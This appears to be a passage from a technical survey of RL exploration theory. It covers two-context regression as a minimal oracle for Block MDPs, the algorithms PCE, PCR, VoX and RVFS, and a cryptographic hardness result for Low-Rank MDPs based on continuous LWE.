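The factor κA arises because the policy may visit a state κ times as often as the state occurs in the data, and always take an action that was taken only 1/A of the time in the data.

In the lock with changing codes, random play reaches every latent state, but κ is $2^{H-1}$. For H = 30, the bound guarantees a loss below 1/2 only if ε is below about 10⁻¹⁹, so an oracle that accurate would be enough to open the lock.

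If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, the learner's actions can serve as labels. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) uses this in an algorithm called Predictive Path Elimination, which Golowich and colleagues adapt to a regression oracle. At each step, their version extends every stored action sequence by every action and compares the resulting sequences in pairs. For each pair, it plays one of the two sequences at random, labels the final observation with the sequence it played, and tests the oracle's predictor on new episodes.

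If both sequences lead to the same state, the label is a coin flip, and no predictor has a mean squared error below 1/4. If they lead to different states, an oracle with a tolerance of 1/16 returns a predictor with an error of at most 1/16. The algorithm discards one of the sequences if the measured error is above 1/8, so it keeps one sequence for each reachable state. In the original lock with 30 presses, this takes fewer than 200 comparisons, although there are about a billion sequences. Data collected with the stored sequences has κ at most the number of latent states, and fitted Q-iteration then learns a policy from it.

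Efroni and colleagues solve one classification problem per step instead of comparing pairs, and allow nearly deterministic transitions. Their algorithm can also recover a map of the latent states.

### Between the easy cases and the lock

Golowich and colleagues leave open the most general family in which regression is enough. Actions can be useful labels even when transitions aren't deterministic. Suppose the code in the lock contains 0 with probability 60% instead of 50%. Pressing 0 then jams the lock 40% of the time, and pressing 1 jams it 60% of the time. If the learner presses at random and uses the label 1 for a press of 0, the average label is 0.4 for jammed images and 0.6 for the others. An oracle with a tolerance well below 0.01 must distinguish these images. The learner can then label each first image by whether pressing 0 jammed the lock, which reveals the first bit of the code,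 and repeat this at each later step.

Another possible condition is a gap between the values of the best and second-best actions. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2020) gives algorithms that need less data when the gap is larger, and Golowich and colleagues cite it as solving Block MDPs with regression when Q* has a gap. The lock has no gap once it has jammed, because both buttons are then worthless. But a bonus of 0.1/H for every press of 0 in every state would create a gap everywhere without revealing anything about the display. The hardness argument would still apply, so a gap of this size is not enough on its own, and the positive result must also depend on something else, such as a stronger subroutine or a simpler function class.

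The missing labels can also come from outside the environment. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) considers learners that can see the latent states during training, as some simulators allow, and notes that one-context regression is then enough to learn an accurate decoder.

Reset access is enough too, as Rohatgi and Foster prove. Their algorithm records some observations $x_1,\dots,x_m$ at step h, returns to them repeatedly, and tries every action. It labels each next observation x′ according to whether it came from a particular recorded observation $x_i$ and action a. If T gives the transition probabilities between latent states, the best prediction is

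$$\frac{T(\phi^*(x')\mid\phi^*(x_i),a)}{\sum_{j,b}T(\phi^*(x')\mid\phi^*(x_j),b)}.$$

In the lock, suppose the learner has recorded one image that means 0 and one that means 1, and tries both buttons from each equally often. It labels each resulting image 1 if it came from the first image and button 0, and 0 otherwise. The average label is 0 for jammed images, because button 0 is right for the first image and so never jams the lock. The average is 1/2 for working images, because pressing button 1 from the second image also leaves the lock working. The oracle can therefore learn to recognize a jam, and the learner can use this to work out which recorded images mean 0 and which mean 1.

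One-context regression is enough here because each recorded observation stays fixed, so the predictor needs only x′ as input. Under episodic access, the learner almost never sees the same observation twice, so a predictor of transitions has to take both observations as inputs, as HOMER's does.

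## The prediction problem that matches exploration in difficulty

HOMER's predictor needs two images to predict whether a transition is real, so one-context regression does not cover its task. Rohatgi and Foster call the two-image version two-context regression and prove that, for Block MDPs under episodic access, it is as hard as reward-free exploration, up to polynomial factors.

### Two images and one label

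In two-context regression, the solver receives independent samples (x, x′, y), where x and x′ are images and the label y is 0 or 1. The average label depends only on the latent states of the two images:

$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid x,x'] = f(\phi^*(x),\phi^*(x'))$$

The solver knows the decoder class Φ but neither the true decoder φ* nor the function f. It must return a predictor R with a small mean squared error:

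$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(R(x,x')-f(\phi^*(x),\phi^*(x'))\big)^2\right]\le\varepsilon$$

The solver only has to succeed on realizable data, which are generated as in a Block MDP. Some joint distribution determines the two latent states, and each image is then drawn independently from the distribution of its own state.

In the building with six rooms, for example, the robot turns left or right at random, and the learner pairs the images from steps 2 and 3. As in HOMER, it leaves half of the pairs unchanged and labels them y = 1, and it mismatches the other half and labels them y = 0. The table shows the probability that a pair is real.

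| Earlier image | Later image: garden | Later image: balcony | Later image: cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Study | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Half of the pairs that contain a kitchen image are real, and so are half of the pairs that contain a garden image. A one-context predictor, which sees only one image, can therefore do no better than 1/2.

Two-context regression needs hardly any more data than one-context regression. A solver with unlimited computing power can try every decoder and every table of averages, and it needs on the order of (S² + log |Φ|)/ε samples for S latent states, up to logarithmic factors. For one-context regression, S replaces S². With six rooms and 2³⁰⁰ decoders, log |Φ| is about 208, so the difference between 36 and 6 is relatively small. If two-context regression is harder, the reason is computing time.

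### Minimal oracles

An oracle is sufficient for exploration if calling it lets a learner explore, in polynomial time, every Block MDP with decoders in Φ. It is necessary if every fast exploration algorithm for these Block MDPs yields a fast implementation of the oracle. Rohatgi and Foster call an oracle minimal if it is both.

One-context regression is necessary for exploration, but Golowich and colleagues used their encrypted lock to show that it is not sufficient. The subroutines of HOMER, MusIK and BRIEE are sufficient (for HOMER, only if every latent state is reachable), but nobody had shown that exploration requires anything as strong. Two-context regression is the first oracle proven both necessary and sufficient.

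### Exploring with a two-context solver

Like HOMER, Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm PCE builds policy covers one step at a time and trains a predictor to tell real transitions from mismatched ones. HOMER then uses its predictor's explicit decoder to sort the next images into groups. PCE has to work without groups because it gets its predictor from a two-context solver, which may return any accurate predictor, including one without a decoder.

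It can use individual images instead. Let f(x, a, x′) be the probability that a transition is real. The learner can handle the action by solving one regression problem per action. The formula for HOMER's best predictor implies that

$$\frac{f(x,a,x')}{1-f(x,a,x')} = \frac{T(\phi^*(x')\mid\phi^*(x),a)}{\rho(\phi^*(x'))},$$

where T gives the transition probabilities between latent states and ρ the share of each latent state among the next images. If x′ stays fixed, the denominator on the right is a constant. The left-hand side is then a reward for taking action a after seeing x, and the policy that collects the most of it is the policy that reaches the room in x′ most often.

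For example, suppose x′ shows the garden, which makes up a quarter of the next images. In the kitchen, the best predictor gives "left" a probability of 0.8, so the reward for going left there is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the reward for every other choice is 0. A policy that always goes left twice gets a total reward of 4, and random play gets 1 on average. Dividing these totals by 4 gives their chances of reaching the garden, 1 and 1/4.

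The learner draws several next images and trains one policy for each, so it does not need to know whether a particular x′ shows the garden. With 20 images, the chance that none shows the garden is about 0.3%. Some policies will be duplicates because several images show the same room, but this only makes the cover larger.

PCE trains these policies with Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, which requires only one-context regression. A two-context solver can do this if every sample has the same meaningless second image. PCE therefore needs only one oracle, whereas HOMER needs one subroutine for regression and another for policy optimization.

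PCE also drops HOMER's assumption that some policy reaches each latent state with at least a minimum probability, so the data may contain almost no images of some room, such as an attic that the current policies rarely enter. The predictor can then be badly wrong there, and a new policy may go to the attic for a reward that doesn't exist. PCE corrects this by adding the new policies to its collection and rebuilding all the covers, now with plenty of images from the attic.

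If a round makes no discovery, its predictions are accurate wherever its policies go, so its covers are good. Each latent state can be a new discovery at most once, and the building has six rooms, so at least one of any seven rounds makes no discovery. The learner can't tell which one, but it can keep the policies from all the rounds, because extra policies never make a cover worse.

With high probability, PCE returns a set Ψ of policies for each step such that every latent state s satisfies

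$$\max_{\pi\in\Psi}\mathbb{P}_\pi(s)\ \ge\ \max_\pi\mathbb{P}_\pi(s)-\varepsilon.$$

The number of episodes PCE needs is at most the number of samples the solver needs, multiplied by a polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, the number of latent states and 1/ε. The solver's error also needs to be only polynomially small. The size of the decoder class affects PCE only through the solver. These results describe polynomial growth, so they do not mean that PCE would beat HOMER or MusIK on a lock of practical size.

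### Turning an exploration algorithm into a predictor

For the other direction, suppose we have a fast exploration algorithm and a set of samples (x, x′, y). Rohatgi and Foster use the samples to simulate an environment with two steps. Each sample provides one episode:

1. Show the learner the image x.
2. Let it choose a guess a for the label, such as 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1.
3. With probability 1 − (a − y)², show it x′. Otherwise, show it a dummy image.

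Suppose x shows the kitchen, x′ shows the garden, and y = 1. If the learner guesses 5/8, it sees the garden with probability 1 − (3/8)² = 55/64, or about 86%, and the dummy image otherwise. If it guesses 0, it always sees the dummy image. For another sample with the same rooms but y = 0, the learner sees the garden about 61% of the time if it guesses 5/8, and always if it guesses 0.

The simulator cannot recognize the rooms, and the simulation never uses them. The simulation is still a Block MDP. The probability of reaching each room at the second step depends only on the first room and the guess, and the second image depends only on its own room because the data are realizable.

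The squared error plays the part that the reward played in the proof that one-context regression is necessary. An exploration algorithm receives no reward, but it tries to reach every latent state as often as possible, and good guesses lead to the real rooms more often. The best guess also depends on the destination. To reach room s′ most often from room s, the learner should guess f(s, s′). A policy π that guesses π(x) falls short of the best possible probability of reaching s′ by

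$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{\phi^*(x')=s'\}\,\big(\pi(x)-f(\phi^*(x),s')\big)^2\right].$$

This is the squared error of π as a predictor, counting only the pairs whose second image shows s′. A policy that reaches the garden nearly as often as possible is therefore an accurate predictor for pairs that end in the garden. In the example, it guesses 5/8 in the kitchen, which is the closest available value to 2/3, and 0 in the study. The best policy for the balcony does the opposite, and the best policy for the cellar always guesses 1/2. The three policies reproduce the three columns of the table of probabilities.

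The reduction still needs a rule for choosing the policy when a new pair arrives, because it isn't told which room x′ shows. One-context regression provides this rule. For each policy π in the cover, the reduction gives each fresh second image x′ the label 1 with probability (π(x) − y)² and the label 0 otherwise. The average label is the policy's squared error against y, which depends only on the room in x′. The table shows these averages.

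| Policy | Guess in the kitchen | Guess in the study | x′ shows the garden | x′ shows the balcony | x′ shows the cellar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the garden | 5/8 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.598 | 0.383 |
| Best for the balcony | 0 | 5/8 | 0.598 | 0.168 | 0.383 |
| Best for the cellar | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

For each new pair, the final predictor uses x′ to estimate each policy's error, picks the policy with the smallest estimate, and returns that policy's guess for x. For a garden image, it picks the policy with the error of 0.168, without identifying the room.

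If the cover is within 0.001 of the best possible probability for each of the three rooms, the policies contribute at most 0.003 to the mean squared error. Rounding to multiples of 1/8 adds at most 1/256, for a total of at most about 0.007. Mistakes in choosing the policy add a little more, but more accurate one-context regression reduces them.

The exploration algorithm can also solve the one-context regression problem. The simulator shows it an image, takes its guess a of the label y, and moves it to a "success" image with probability 1 − (a − y)² and to a "failure" image otherwise. The policy with the highest probability of reaching "success" is therefore the best predictor of the label.

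These simulations require images that the learner can recognize as dummies. The regularity condition on Φ therefore requires dummy observations that every candidate decoder maps to latent states of their own. For a camera, these could be an all-black and an all-white picture. The condition is mild because adding such images to a class does not make its prediction problems much harder. A predictor can recognize them and keep a separate average for each.

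### The gap between one image and two

By the theorem, for each regular decoder class Φ, a polynomial-time algorithm for two-context regression over Φ gives one for reward-free exploration in the Block MDPs with decoders in Φ, and vice versa. This holds even if the complexity of both problems is unknown.

The LPN environments of Golowich and colleagues show the same pattern in numbers. In the example with noise 0.4, a one-context solver gets equations with noise 0.45 from a label that agrees with the latent bit 75% of the time, and an exploring learner gets 0.48. Now suppose the label concerns two observations and agrees 75% of the time with the sum of their bits, modulo 2. Neither bit alone is correlated with the label, so the solver has to add both parities and the label to cancel the bits. The result is correct with probability

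$$0.52\times 0.75+0.48\times 0.25 = 0.51,$$

so the noise rate is 0.49. Two-context regression has the same weakness as exploration in these environments, since both combine two environment errors.

Golowich and colleagues posed the open problem of finding Block MDPs in which regression is fast but exploration is slow. By the equivalence, such environments exist for a regular class exactly when one-context regression over the class is fast but two-context regression is slow. We can therefore set aside policies and episodes and look for a class of decoders in which relations between two images are much harder to learn than properties of one.

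### What resets change

PCR, Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm for reset access, returns to recorded observations and predicts whether a next image x′ came from taking a particular action at a particular one of them. With m recorded observations, it replaces one two-context problem with m one-context problems per action.

The target of each prediction is the probability of reaching the room shown in x′ from that observation and action, divided by the sum of these probabilities over all recorded observations and actions. For a given x′, this sum is the same for every observation and action, so the learner can fix x′, as in PCE, and treat the target as a reward proportional to the probability of reaching that room. Suppose the robot has recorded ten kitchen images and ten study images. If x′ shows the garden, the target is 1/10 for each kitchen image combined with "left" and 0 for everything else.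 If x′ shows the cellar, the target is 1/20 for each of the 20 images combined with "right".

These rewards exist only for recorded images, but a policy has to act on new ones. To extend them, the learner can use one-context regression again, with the recorded images as inputs and the rewards as labels. This gives a reward for any image the robot might see at that step, and Policy Search by Dynamic Programming finds a policy that maximizes it. With more recorded images, each label gets smaller, so the regression has to be more accurate, but the required accuracy remains polynomial.

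Resets therefore have a computational benefit unrelated to saving data. Polynomially many episodes are enough to explore a Block MDP with or without resets. With a one-context solver and resets, PCR also runs in polynomial time. Without resets, no fast learner that uses the same kind of solver can open the encrypted lock, unless the solver is exponentially accurate. A learner that could explore the lock quickly could also open it, because regression on data from a policy cover is enough to maximize a reward.

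The comparison treats calls to the solver as taking little compute, although regression in the encrypted lock is itself intractable. Showing that resets make an intractable environment easy in ordinary computing time would again require a decoder class for which one-context regression is fast and two-context regression is slow.

Practical algorithms use resets too, since a simulator or video game can usually save its state. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) explores with a tree search guided by uncertainty and doesn't optimize a policy while it explores. The method doesn't need deterministic dynamics or observations divided into cells by hand. It addresses a different difficulty from PCR, which still trains policies at every step, but both save work by resetting to an earlier state instead of learning how to return to it.

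### Why the lower bound is weaker with resets

One-context regression is sufficient under reset access, but Rohatgi and Foster prove necessity only for its noiseless version, in which the label is an exact function of the latent state. They therefore call one-context regression near-minimal.

The simulation explains the difference. Under episodic access, each image x appears once, and one label is enough to respond to the learner's guess. With resets, the learner can return to x and guess 100 times. A real environment would draw a fresh label each time, so if the true average label is 0.7, about 70 of the 100 labels would be ones. The simulator has only one label for x, and if it reused that label for all 100 guesses, the learner's guarantee would no longer apply. If the label is an exact function of the room, all 100 fresh labels would be the same, so the simulation is correct.

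For some decoder classes, noise makes regression much harder. If the decoders are parities, noiseless regression is easy, but noisy regression is the LPN problem. The lower bound for resets is therefore vacuous for these decoders, while PCR would have to solve LPN to explore.

| Oracle | Episodic access | Reset access |
|---|---|---|
| One-context regression | necessary, not sufficient | sufficient, necessary only without noise |
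| Two-context regression | necessary and sufficient | sufficient |

### Learning with a reward

The necessity proof applies to learners that explore every latent state. Many learners have a single reward to maximize and could ignore most of those states. For them, one-context regression is necessary but not sufficient, as the encrypted lock shows, and two-context regression is sufficient. The minimal oracle lies somewhere between the two, and nobody has identified it.

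The two-step simulation does not work here, because the simulator would have to choose a reward. A reward for reaching the garden would force the learner to predict labels for pairs that end in the garden, but the simulator can't recognize garden images. If it instead gave a reward of 1 for any image other than the dummy, the best guess would be the average label given x alone. That average is 1/2 in both the kitchen and the study, so the learner would provide no information about pairs.

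### Weaker covers

The proof also requires covers that reach each latent state almost as often as possible. The usual definition requires only a fixed fraction of the highest probability, such as one half, which is enough for most purposes. If a cover reaches every state half as often as possible, each state has at least half as much data as it could, and the error bound of fitted Q-iteration grows by a factor of at most √2.

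In the two-step simulation, however, a weak cover contains no information. A learner that always guesses 1/2 reaches each room in three quarters of the episodes whose second image shows it, because (1/2 − y)² is 1/4 for both labels. No policy can do better than reaching the room in all of these episodes, so this single policy is a cover with a fraction of 3/4, although it predicts nothing. It reaches the garden with 90% of the best possible probability.

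Longer episodes might magnify the difference. If a learner had to make 20 good guesses in a row, and a constant guess were 10% less likely than the best policy to succeed each time, the constant guess would succeed on all 20 only about 12% as often. But to test guesses for the garden 20 times, the simulator would need 20 pairs whose second images all show the garden, and finding them is part of the problem it is meant to solve. Whether weak covers are easier to compute than strong ones remains open.

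### Predictors and explicit decoders

A proper oracle must return a member of a given class, such as a decoder from Φ together with a table of averages, while an improper oracle may return any program that predicts well. Rohatgi and Foster's equivalence is about improper oracles. Improper oracles suit the reductions because an exploration algorithm returns policies, which need not contain a decoder.

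The difference can be large even for simple classes. Suppose a decoder checks whether an image satisfies at least one of three conditions, each of which requires certain pixels to be black or white. Finding three such conditions that fit a set of labelled images is NP-hard in general. But every such decoder is equivalent to a longer list of checks, all of which must pass, on at most three pixels each, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find such a list that fits the images. An algorithm that requires a proper oracle, like HOMER, may therefore need a harder subroutine than the environment requires.

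A proper oracle might still be useful where an improper one is not, because a decoder gives more information about an image than a single prediction does. It would not help with one-context regression in the encrypted lock. The labels there are coin flips in every latent state, so every decoder fits them equally well when the table of averages contains only 1/2. It is unknown how much explicit decoders help in other settings.

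Neural network training is proper in form because it returns weights for a fixed architecture, but the weights are not guaranteed to fit best. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* uses an oracle of this type, which takes a parameter space, a source of data and a loss function, and returns parameters from that space. The computation needed for other subroutines, such as evaluating a policy, is then measured by how many oracle calls they make and how accurate each call must be.

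### Work since 2025

Later papers have mostly studied how many oracle calls an algorithm makes, not how weak the oracle can be. For single-step episodes with finitely many actions, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency in Policy Optimization* (2026) cites algorithms that call a regression oracle on the order of log log T times in T rounds. With base-2 logarithms and a million rounds, log log T is between 4 and 5. For longer episodes, earlier algorithms that use this kind of oracle to limit the total reward lost while learning covered only MDPs with finitely many states and actions. The paper extends the approach to larger environments and counts calls to both an estimation oracle and a policy-optimization oracle.

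Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, change the primitive operation. Their learner improves a pre-trained language model that it can access only by sampling responses. They show that if the model rarely produces good responses, any algorithm of this kind takes a long time, even when little feedback would be enough to identify the good ones. They also give an algorithm whose running time matches this lower bound. As with two-context regression, the upper and lower bounds match because they compare the difficulty of exploring with the power of the primitive operation in both directions.

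No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have found the minimal oracle for learning with a reward or closed the gap between noisy and noiseless regression under reset access.

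## Low-Rank MDPs: where the same subroutines stop working

A Block MDP needs a short list of latent states. In one of Steier's examples, the condition of a patient in intensive care may come down to a few regimes such as stable, deteriorating or septic. In another, the state of a robot arm consists of about twenty continuous quantities such as joint angles, which no short list can cover. Low-Rank MDPs replace the list with a vector of d features. The regression subroutines that suffice for Block MDPs are not known to suffice here, and in one setting they are too weak under a standard cryptographic assumption.

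### Unknown features

In a Low-Rank MDP, the probability of moving from observation x to observation x′ after action a is

$$T_h(x'\mid x,a) = \langle \phi_h^*(x,a),\ \mu_{h+1}^*(x')\rangle.$$

A low-rank MDP has the same formula as a linear MDP, but the learner knows φ\* only in the linear case. In a low-rank MDP it knows neither φ\* nor μ\*, only a class Φ of candidate feature maps that contains φ\*, such as all neural networks of a certain size.

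Every Block MDP is a Low-Rank MDP. The building with six rooms and two actions can be described with 12 features, one for each pair of a room and an action. The vector φ\*(x, a) has a 1 in the position for the room shown in image x and the action a, and zeros elsewhere. The same position of μ\*(x′) contains the probability that this room and action lead to the image x′, so the inner product is the transition probability.

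Other Low-Rank MDPs have features that are not indicators. The vector (0.3, 0.7), for example, can mean that the next observation comes from one distribution 30% of the time and another 70% of the time. Features can also be negative. *Efficient Model-Free Exploration in Low-Rank MDPs* (Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, 2023) points out that rewriting such an environment with non-negative features can require exponentially more features.

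### VoX

In Low-Rank MDPs, Rep-UCB needs a second class of candidates, for μ\*, and OLIVE has to search the whole function class. VoX (Volumetric Exploration), by Mhammedi, Block and colleagues, was the first algorithm to work in all Low-Rank MDPs with only the class Φ and without such a search.

VoX uses the fact that a policy π reaches x′ at step h + 1 with probability

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(x') = \langle \mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi_h^*(x_h,a_h)],\ \mu_{h+1}^*(x')\rangle,$$

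which depends on π only through d average features. Suppose the average features of d policies π₁, …, π_d form a barycentric spanner, so that those of any other policy are a weighted sum of them with weights between −2 and 2. The probability of reaching x′ is then the same weighted sum of the probabilities for the d policies, so it is at most 2d times the largest of them. In the building, 12 policies are therefore enough to reach every image at least 1/24 as often as possible, no matter how many images there are.

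Since VoX doesn't know φ\*, it learns features for each step from data and builds the spanner from those. The learned features are accurate only on average over the data. This is enough for a spanner, which concerns only average features, whereas exploration bonuses involve their squares. Up to logarithmic factors, VoX needs on the order of

$$\frac{A^2d^{13}H^6\,(d+\log|\Phi|)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

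episodes. For the building with 2³⁰⁰ candidates and ε = 0.1, that is about 7 × 10²¹, compared with 10¹⁵ for MusIK, which works only in Block MDPs.

### The difficulty of min-max problems

VoX learns the features by solving a min-max problem much like BRIEE's, in which an adversary looks for test functions that the features predict badly. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) introduced this objective, but its algorithm, MOFFLE, required non-negative features and reachable states.

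An algorithm for a minimization problem can follow the slope of a single loss downhill and use that loss to measure its progress. In a min-max problem, the algorithm can evaluate its features only by finding the worst test function for them, which is itself a difficult search. Each improvement to the features also changes the search for the test function, and vice versa.

For example, suppose one player chooses u to minimize the product uv, and an opponent chooses v to maximize it. The best choice is u = 0, since otherwise the opponent can make the product as large as it likes. If they start at u = 1 and v = 0 and take gradient steps of size 0.1, they circle the solution and move 0.5% further away with each step. After 1,000 steps, their distance from it has grown from 1 to about 145. If a single player minimized u² with the same step size, u would shrink by 20% per step.

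Minimization can also be hard. Golowich and colleagues note that whether gradient descent succeeds depends on subtle features of the loss. Min-max training can work in practice, as it did in BRIEE's experiments on combination locks.

### RVFS

With reset access, the learner can approximate value functions instead of learning features. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with resets, polynomially many episodes are enough in Low-Rank MDPs if the learner has a function class that contains Q\*. The learner can return to a state many times and average over the next states, so it can estimate Bellman errors directly. But their algorithm for this result, SimGolf, relies on global optimism and is slow.

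The faster algorithm, RVFS (Recursive Value Function Search), needs a function class that contains the value functions of all policies, or only V\* if the best action in each state is better than the others by a fixed margin. It also needs a subroutine that checks whether a state is familiar. Among the functions that nearly agree with the current estimate on past data, the subroutine looks for the one that disagrees with it most on the next states. If the disagreement is large, RVFS explores from that state.

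Rohatgi and Foster classify this subroutine as agnostic, cost-sensitive regression. Unlike one-context regression, agnostic regression requires a nearly best fit in the class even when no function in the class describes the data exactly. They ask whether one-context regression is enough for Low-Rank MDPs with resets, as it is for Block MDPs.

### Images that depend on the door

Their answer uses Generalized Block MDPs, in which the images of a room can depend on the door the robot came through. In a Block MDP, the probability of the next image x′ is T(s′ | s, a) q(x′ | s′), the probability of reaching room s′ times the probability of the image in that room. In a Generalized Block MDP, this probability can be any function of x′, the current latent state φ\*(x) and the action a.

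The 12 indicator features still work, because the entries of μ\*(x′) can be any probabilities. A hardness result for Generalized Block MDPs therefore applies to Low-Rank MDPs. Regression also still consists of one ordinary one-context problem for each action.

Rohatgi and Foster choose half-spaces as decoders. An observation is a list of n real numbers, and its latent state is 1 if ⟨θ, x⟩ ≥ 0 for a secret vector θ and 0 otherwise. One-context regression then takes polynomial time. For example, suppose the label is 1 with probability 0.8 on one side of the boundary and 0.3 on the other. If we change each 1 to a 0 with probability 1/11, these probabilities become 8/11 and 3/11, so the label indicates the wrong side with probability 3/11 on both sides. Fast algorithms for learning half-spaces from labels with such symmetric errors have existed since the 1990s. Since the true probabilities are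 unknown, the solver tries a fine grid of values and keeps the predictor that does best on fresh data.

Exploration with these decoders is still hard, even with reset access, if continuous learning with errors is hard. This holds with only two actions and two latent states, even if the learner only has to find policies that reach each latent state with probability within a polynomial factor of the maximum.

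### Continuous learning with errors

The problem involves a secret direction w, a vector of length 1 in t dimensions. Each sample consists of a random vector y, whose entries are normally distributed, and a number

$$z = \gamma\langle y,w\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where e is a small normally distributed error. "Modulo 1" means that only the fractional part remains. Rohatgi and Foster set γ = 2√t and the size of the error to 1/t, so for t = 100, γ is 20 and the error is about 0.01. If ⟨y, w⟩ is 0.13, then z is 0.6, give or take 0.01. Anyone who knows w can predict z, but to everyone else it looks like a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The assumption is that no algorithm running in time $2^{t^\delta}$, for a constant δ < 1, can tell such samples from samples with a uniformly random z noticeably better than by chance.

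As with LPN, the noise is essential. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang introduced the problem in *Continuous LWE* (2020) and gave a fast algorithm for the version without noise. They also showed that a fast algorithm for the noisy version would give a fast quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a nonzero grid point close to the origin, given only long vectors that generate the grid.

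In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022), Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan replaced the quantum argument with a classical reduction from learning with errors (LWE), the problem behind much of lattice cryptography. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) reports that theorists have since used the assumption that continuous LWE is hard to plant undetectable backdoors in machine learning models and to design encryption schemes. The assumption concerns classical computers, so the quantum attack on structured lattice problems that CIRG described in 2026 does not refute it.

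### Two clouds that look the same

Suppose we keep only the samples whose z is close to 0. Their vectors y lie near parallel planes perpendicular to w, spaced 0.05 apart when γ = 20. Researchers call these layers Gaussian pancakes. The vectors whose z is close to 1/2 lie near the planes halfway between. Without knowing w, nobody can efficiently distinguish either set from ordinary Gaussian samples.

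Someone who knows w can separate the two groups of vectors with a polynomial in ⟨y, w⟩ that changes sign between neighbouring planes. For t = 100, about 99.7% of the vectors have ⟨y, w⟩ between −1.2 and 1.2, and a polynomial of degree 96 has enough sign changes to cover this range. Outside this range, the polynomial has the wrong sign on some planes.

A polynomial becomes a half-space if the observation x lists all products of up to 96 entries of y, because the polynomial is linear in these products. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) uses this construction to prove that learning half-spaces agnostically is hard. Kane and colleagues used the same construction to make the optimal values in $M_\varphi$ linear.

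For t = 100 there would be about 10⁵⁸ different products, so the result is about growth rates, not environments of practical size. As n grows, Rohatgi and Foster choose t slightly below (log n)² and a degree slightly below log n, so that all the products fit into n numbers. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n then takes roughly $2^{\sqrt t}$ time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is far too little to solve continuous learning with errors.

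### The approximate lock

Rohatgi and Foster build a combination lock with a fixed secret code and a different secret direction for each step. The first observation comes from an ordinary normal distribution, and the lock starts out working if that observation falls on the positive side of the first half-space. If the lock is working and the learner takes the correct action, the next observation comes from the layers mostly on the positive side of the next half-space. Otherwise it comes from the layers mostly on the negative side. A learner that enters the correct code ends on the positive side with probability at least 1/4. Any other policy ends there only in the rare cases where an observation falls on the wrong side of a boundary.

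The proof replaces the layers with ordinary normal clouds, starting from the last step:

1. Replace the last observation. If an efficient learner behaved differently as a result, we could use it to tell layers from a normal cloud. We can simulate the rest of the lock, because we choose the code and the earlier directions ourselves and never have to decode the last observation.
2. The observation before it no longer affects anything, so nobody has to decode that one either. Replace it in the same way, and continue back to the start.
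3. Every observation after the first now comes from the same cloud, whatever the learner does, so the observations contain no information about the code.

The learner can now only guess among $2^{H-1}$ possible codes, and this number exceeds any polynomial in $n$ when $H$ grows slightly faster than $\log n$. Being able to reset to an earlier observation doesn't help, because the simulator can draw as many next observations from it as the learner requests.

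### Ratios of transition probabilities

A solver for one-context regression does not open this lock. Suppose the lock starts out working half the time, and the learner acts at random at the first step and labels each second observation by whether it took action 1. If action 1 is correct, the label is always 1 on the positive layers and is 1 with probability 1/3 on the negative layers. The label therefore depends on whether the layer is positive or negative, which does not match the side of the boundary in a few outlying layers. No half-space describes the labels exactly, so the fast regression algorithm has no guarantee. An agnostic solver could handle these exceptions, but by Tiegel's result, a fast one would break the assumption.

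Rohatgi and Foster trace this failure to weight functions, which are ratios between the probabilities of reaching the same observation in two ways. In a Block MDP,

$$\frac{\mathbb{P}(x'\mid x_1,a_1)}{\mathbb{P}(x'\mid x_2,a_2)} = \frac{T(s'\mid s_1,a_1)\,q(x'\mid s')}{T(s'\mid s_2,a_2)\,q(x'\mid s')} = \frac{T(s'\mid s_1,a_1)}{T(s'\mid s_2,a_2)},$$

where s₁, s₂ and s′ are the latent states of x₁, x₂ and x′. The image probabilities cancel, so the decoder is enough to express the ratio. HOMER, MusIK and PCR, the algorithm for Block MDPs with resets, all rely on this. In a Generalized Block MDP, the two image probabilities can differ, and the ratio can be any function of x′. If the cellar looks different from each door, the ratio for a cellar image depends on details of the image that the decoder ignores.

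This suggests giving the learner a class of functions that contains the ratios, and a regression solver for that class. Rohatgi and Foster cite an algorithm by Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy that already optimizes over weight functions, although it also needs a subroutine for policy optimization. The theorem proves only that exploration can be hard when the decoder cannot express the ratios, not that the ratios separate easy environments from hard ones.

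### Open questions about stronger subroutines

It is not known whether exploration in Low-Rank MDPs requires agnostic regression. The lock is hard for the same reason as agnostic learning of half-spaces, but Rohatgi and Foster give no general way to turn an exploration algorithm into an agnostic solver. If agnostic regression were necessary, the requirement would be severe even for simple data. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) derives the hardness of agnostic learning from continuous learning with errors, for normally distributed data and half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

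For episodic access, nobody knows whether a low-rank version of two-context regression is enough. Proving that it is could be difficult, because a proof would probably imply that learning the intersection of two half-spaces from noisy labels is hard. Exploration is hard with half-space decoders, so if two-context regression were enough, it would also be hard for these decoders, and it probably reduces to learning such intersections. Current methods seem far from proving that learning them is hard. Tiegel's lower bound in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2024) is super-polynomial only if the number of half-spaces grows with the dimension.

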